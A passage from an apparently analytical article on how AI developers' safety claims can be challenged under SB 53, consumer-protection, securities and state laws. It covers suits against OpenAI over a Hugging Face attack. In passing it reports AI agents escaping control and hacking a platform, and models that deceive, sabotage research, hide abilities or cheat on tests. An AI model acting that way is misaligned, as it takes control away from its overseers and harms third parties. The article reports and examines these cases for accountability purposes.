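The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. For the smallest company subject to the strictest rules, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

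One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would give companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That could happen in interviews and blog posts, but it is less of a problem for formal safety documents, because SB 53 requires companies to publish them.

SB 53 imposes no general duty to correct an old report. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can make the change before explaining it. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the type of redaction and the reason as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An Attorney General who investigated a claim within that time could therefore ask for the full text.

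The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These documents are exempt from public records requests. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the remaining one applies only when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

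SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not mention reports to outside evaluators, so it would not clearly have protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed for what they allegedly told outsiders. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, which probably excludes most embedded evaluators.

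Separate rules from California's privacy agency, in force since January 2026, require companies that handle large amounts of personal data to have an independent auditor check their cybersecurity every year. The auditor can be an employee. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue have until April 2028 to complete the first report. The audits cover how well a company protects people's data, so they would not test a claim that a model is safe.

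### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came roughly a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, and the company's chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

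*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's system card.

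Outsiders could check part of this dispute because the framework and the system card are public. They could not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no definitive test for that and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own.

OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the framework, but it wrote the framework and could have fixed the wording before the release. That would have been much more convincing than an explanation in the system card. Ambiguity may also be a weaker defence than it seems. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but doesn't mention failure to follow the framework, which the law lists as a separate violation.

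The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project could not itself sue under SB 53, so it had no way to get a ruling.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can win a case over misleading statements by showing that they were likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company intended to deceive. The law covers statements about any kind of risk.

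Much of the complaint is about safety claims. The state says OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with strong monitoring and secure test environments. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

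IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but even minor cases could help the state, because it is disputing a claim of constant oversight and does not need every lapse to have caused harm.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His point about other labs is fair with respect to the risk, but it doesn't answer the allegation about what OpenAI told the public. If other companies made similar promises and had similar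 lapses, the state could sue them too.

#### What the subpoena produced

Before suing, Bonta used his power to demand information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. It also asked anyone with relevant information to contact the state, and doing so is about the most an outside critic can do at this stage.

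The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that it has briefed the office several times and has not stonewalled. Both accounts could be true, since a company can choose what to present in a briefing without producing the particular records a subpoena requires.

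Other states have made similar demands. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the same attack in August. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. In June, 42 attorneys general had already demanded documents about OpenAI's business practices and its effect on users, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). The FTC has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but such investigations can take years.

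The lawsuit gives California a stronger way to get evidence. In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a party to comply. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. But the judge can seal trade secrets, and a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from the public.

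#### What the state wants

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money or profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. In a hypothetical case, if the court counted 40 misleading statements, the two named defendants would owe $200,000 between them. If it instead counted each of a million customers who saw the statements, they would owe $5 billion.

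Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has filed over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

One drawback is that the state is relying partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September, OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency about incidents even when unsure of their importance. If each disclosure becomes evidence against it, its lawyers may advise it to publish less. The state can reasonably answer that a company shouldn't escape the law by confessing, but a court could still reduce this problem by imposing lower penalties on companies that disclose promptly.

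### When critics sue for themselves

Four non-profit groups filed their own case under the Unfair Competition Law a few days before the state did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models. The other plaintiffs include the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

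California says that OpenAI's reassurances were misleading. The non-profits instead quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe, say that the warnings are correct, and argue that companies that believe them have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. A developer can therefore be sued for admitting a risk as well as for playing it down.

Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case between doctors and the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to deal with the practice. A researcher who merely reran a test and got a lower score would probably not meet the requirement, but a customer who paid for a product because of the false score would have a better chance.

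### A consumer-protection case: Workado

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising anywhere in the United States. It needs no special AI law, because it already requires companies to have reasonable evidence for objective product claims when they make them. An outside critic usually has to show that a claim is wrong, but the FTC can win by showing that the company had no good reason to think it was right.

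Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, while Workado presented it as suitable for a much wider range of text. Independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

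The 98% figure may have been a fair measurement of something, like the scores for the experimental version of Llama 4. But Workado lacked evidence that the figure applied to the texts its customers would check.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado had to stop making claims about the accuracy of its detection tools without competent and reliable evidence, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports for several years. It did not have to pay a fine. The order was still stronger than most voluntary corrections by AI developers, because it required Workado to contact people who might have relied on the claim. Workado can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks the order.

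The FTC's approach would work well for a disputed benchmark score but less well for a claim such as "the best-aligned model in the world", which a company could defend as a vague boast that nobody would take as a measurement. A company that wrote that its model cheated in only 0.8% of tests would need the tests to support that number.

### A securities case: Presto

Securities law protects investors, so it applies to claims that could affect a decision to buy or sell shares. Presto Automation, which was listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking.

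The SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that, for a time, its deployed units used another company's speech recognition technology. Presto therefore already had the missing evidence about how often staff intervened and whose technology it was using. AI developers face similar questions whenever they announce that a model solved a problem "on its own".

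In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the relevant securities rules. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and poor finances. The order was little more of a punishment than a journal's retraction notice, though a second violation would have been much riskier for Presto.

### Why stock-market listings matter

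For most of their history, the leading AI start-ups had no public shareholders to mislead, but that is changing. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing the same month. The non-profits' complaint cites an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on November 10.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it describes its business and risks in a registration statement. If the statement contains a materially false claim or omits something important, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. Suppose investors hold 10 million shares that fall from $100 to $80 each after a safety claim is shown to be false. Their losses would be $200 million, or 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had another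 cause, such as a bad week for technology shares.

Investors can also sue over claims made outside the registration statement, such as a launch post or an executive's message that moves the share price, but they must prove that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A deleted post or an unannounced edit then becomes a legal problem, because lawyers will ask who changed the claim, when, and what they knew.

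"The risk is very low" is harder to challenge in court because it is an opinion. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company supported its opinion in a registration statement with a staff survey, but didn't say that several people had first given less reassuring answers, investors could argue that it had left out an important fact. They would still have to show that the omission mattered to the investment.

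Listings also encourage companies to describe risks frankly, because a clear warning is a good defence if something goes wrong. The non-profits quote Anthropic's warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. A critic can compare such a warning with the company's system cards. The two may be compatible, since an event can be both very unlikely and uninsurable, but the company will have to explain how.

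### New York, the White House Accord and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, with some stricter terms. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and private critics can't sue under it. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers and may give critics a more specialised place to send evidence.

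At the federal level, the only general commitment to outside evaluation is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026, and promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Accord doesn't give regulators the power to demand to see the evaluation, and a company can leave without paying a penalty.

The promise may still have some legal effect. If a company tells customers it is complying with the Accord when it isn't, the FTC or a state could treat that as deceptive. A company that openly withdrew, or stopped mentioning the Accord, would be much harder to challenge.

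Members of Congress had made three main proposals for binding AI rules as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ on how much they would require in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions the developers did not intend.

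The SAFE AI Act would make the most difference to a disputed safety claim, because its evaluators would work for the government, as bank examiners do. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, evaluators would probably not start work before the second half of 2028.
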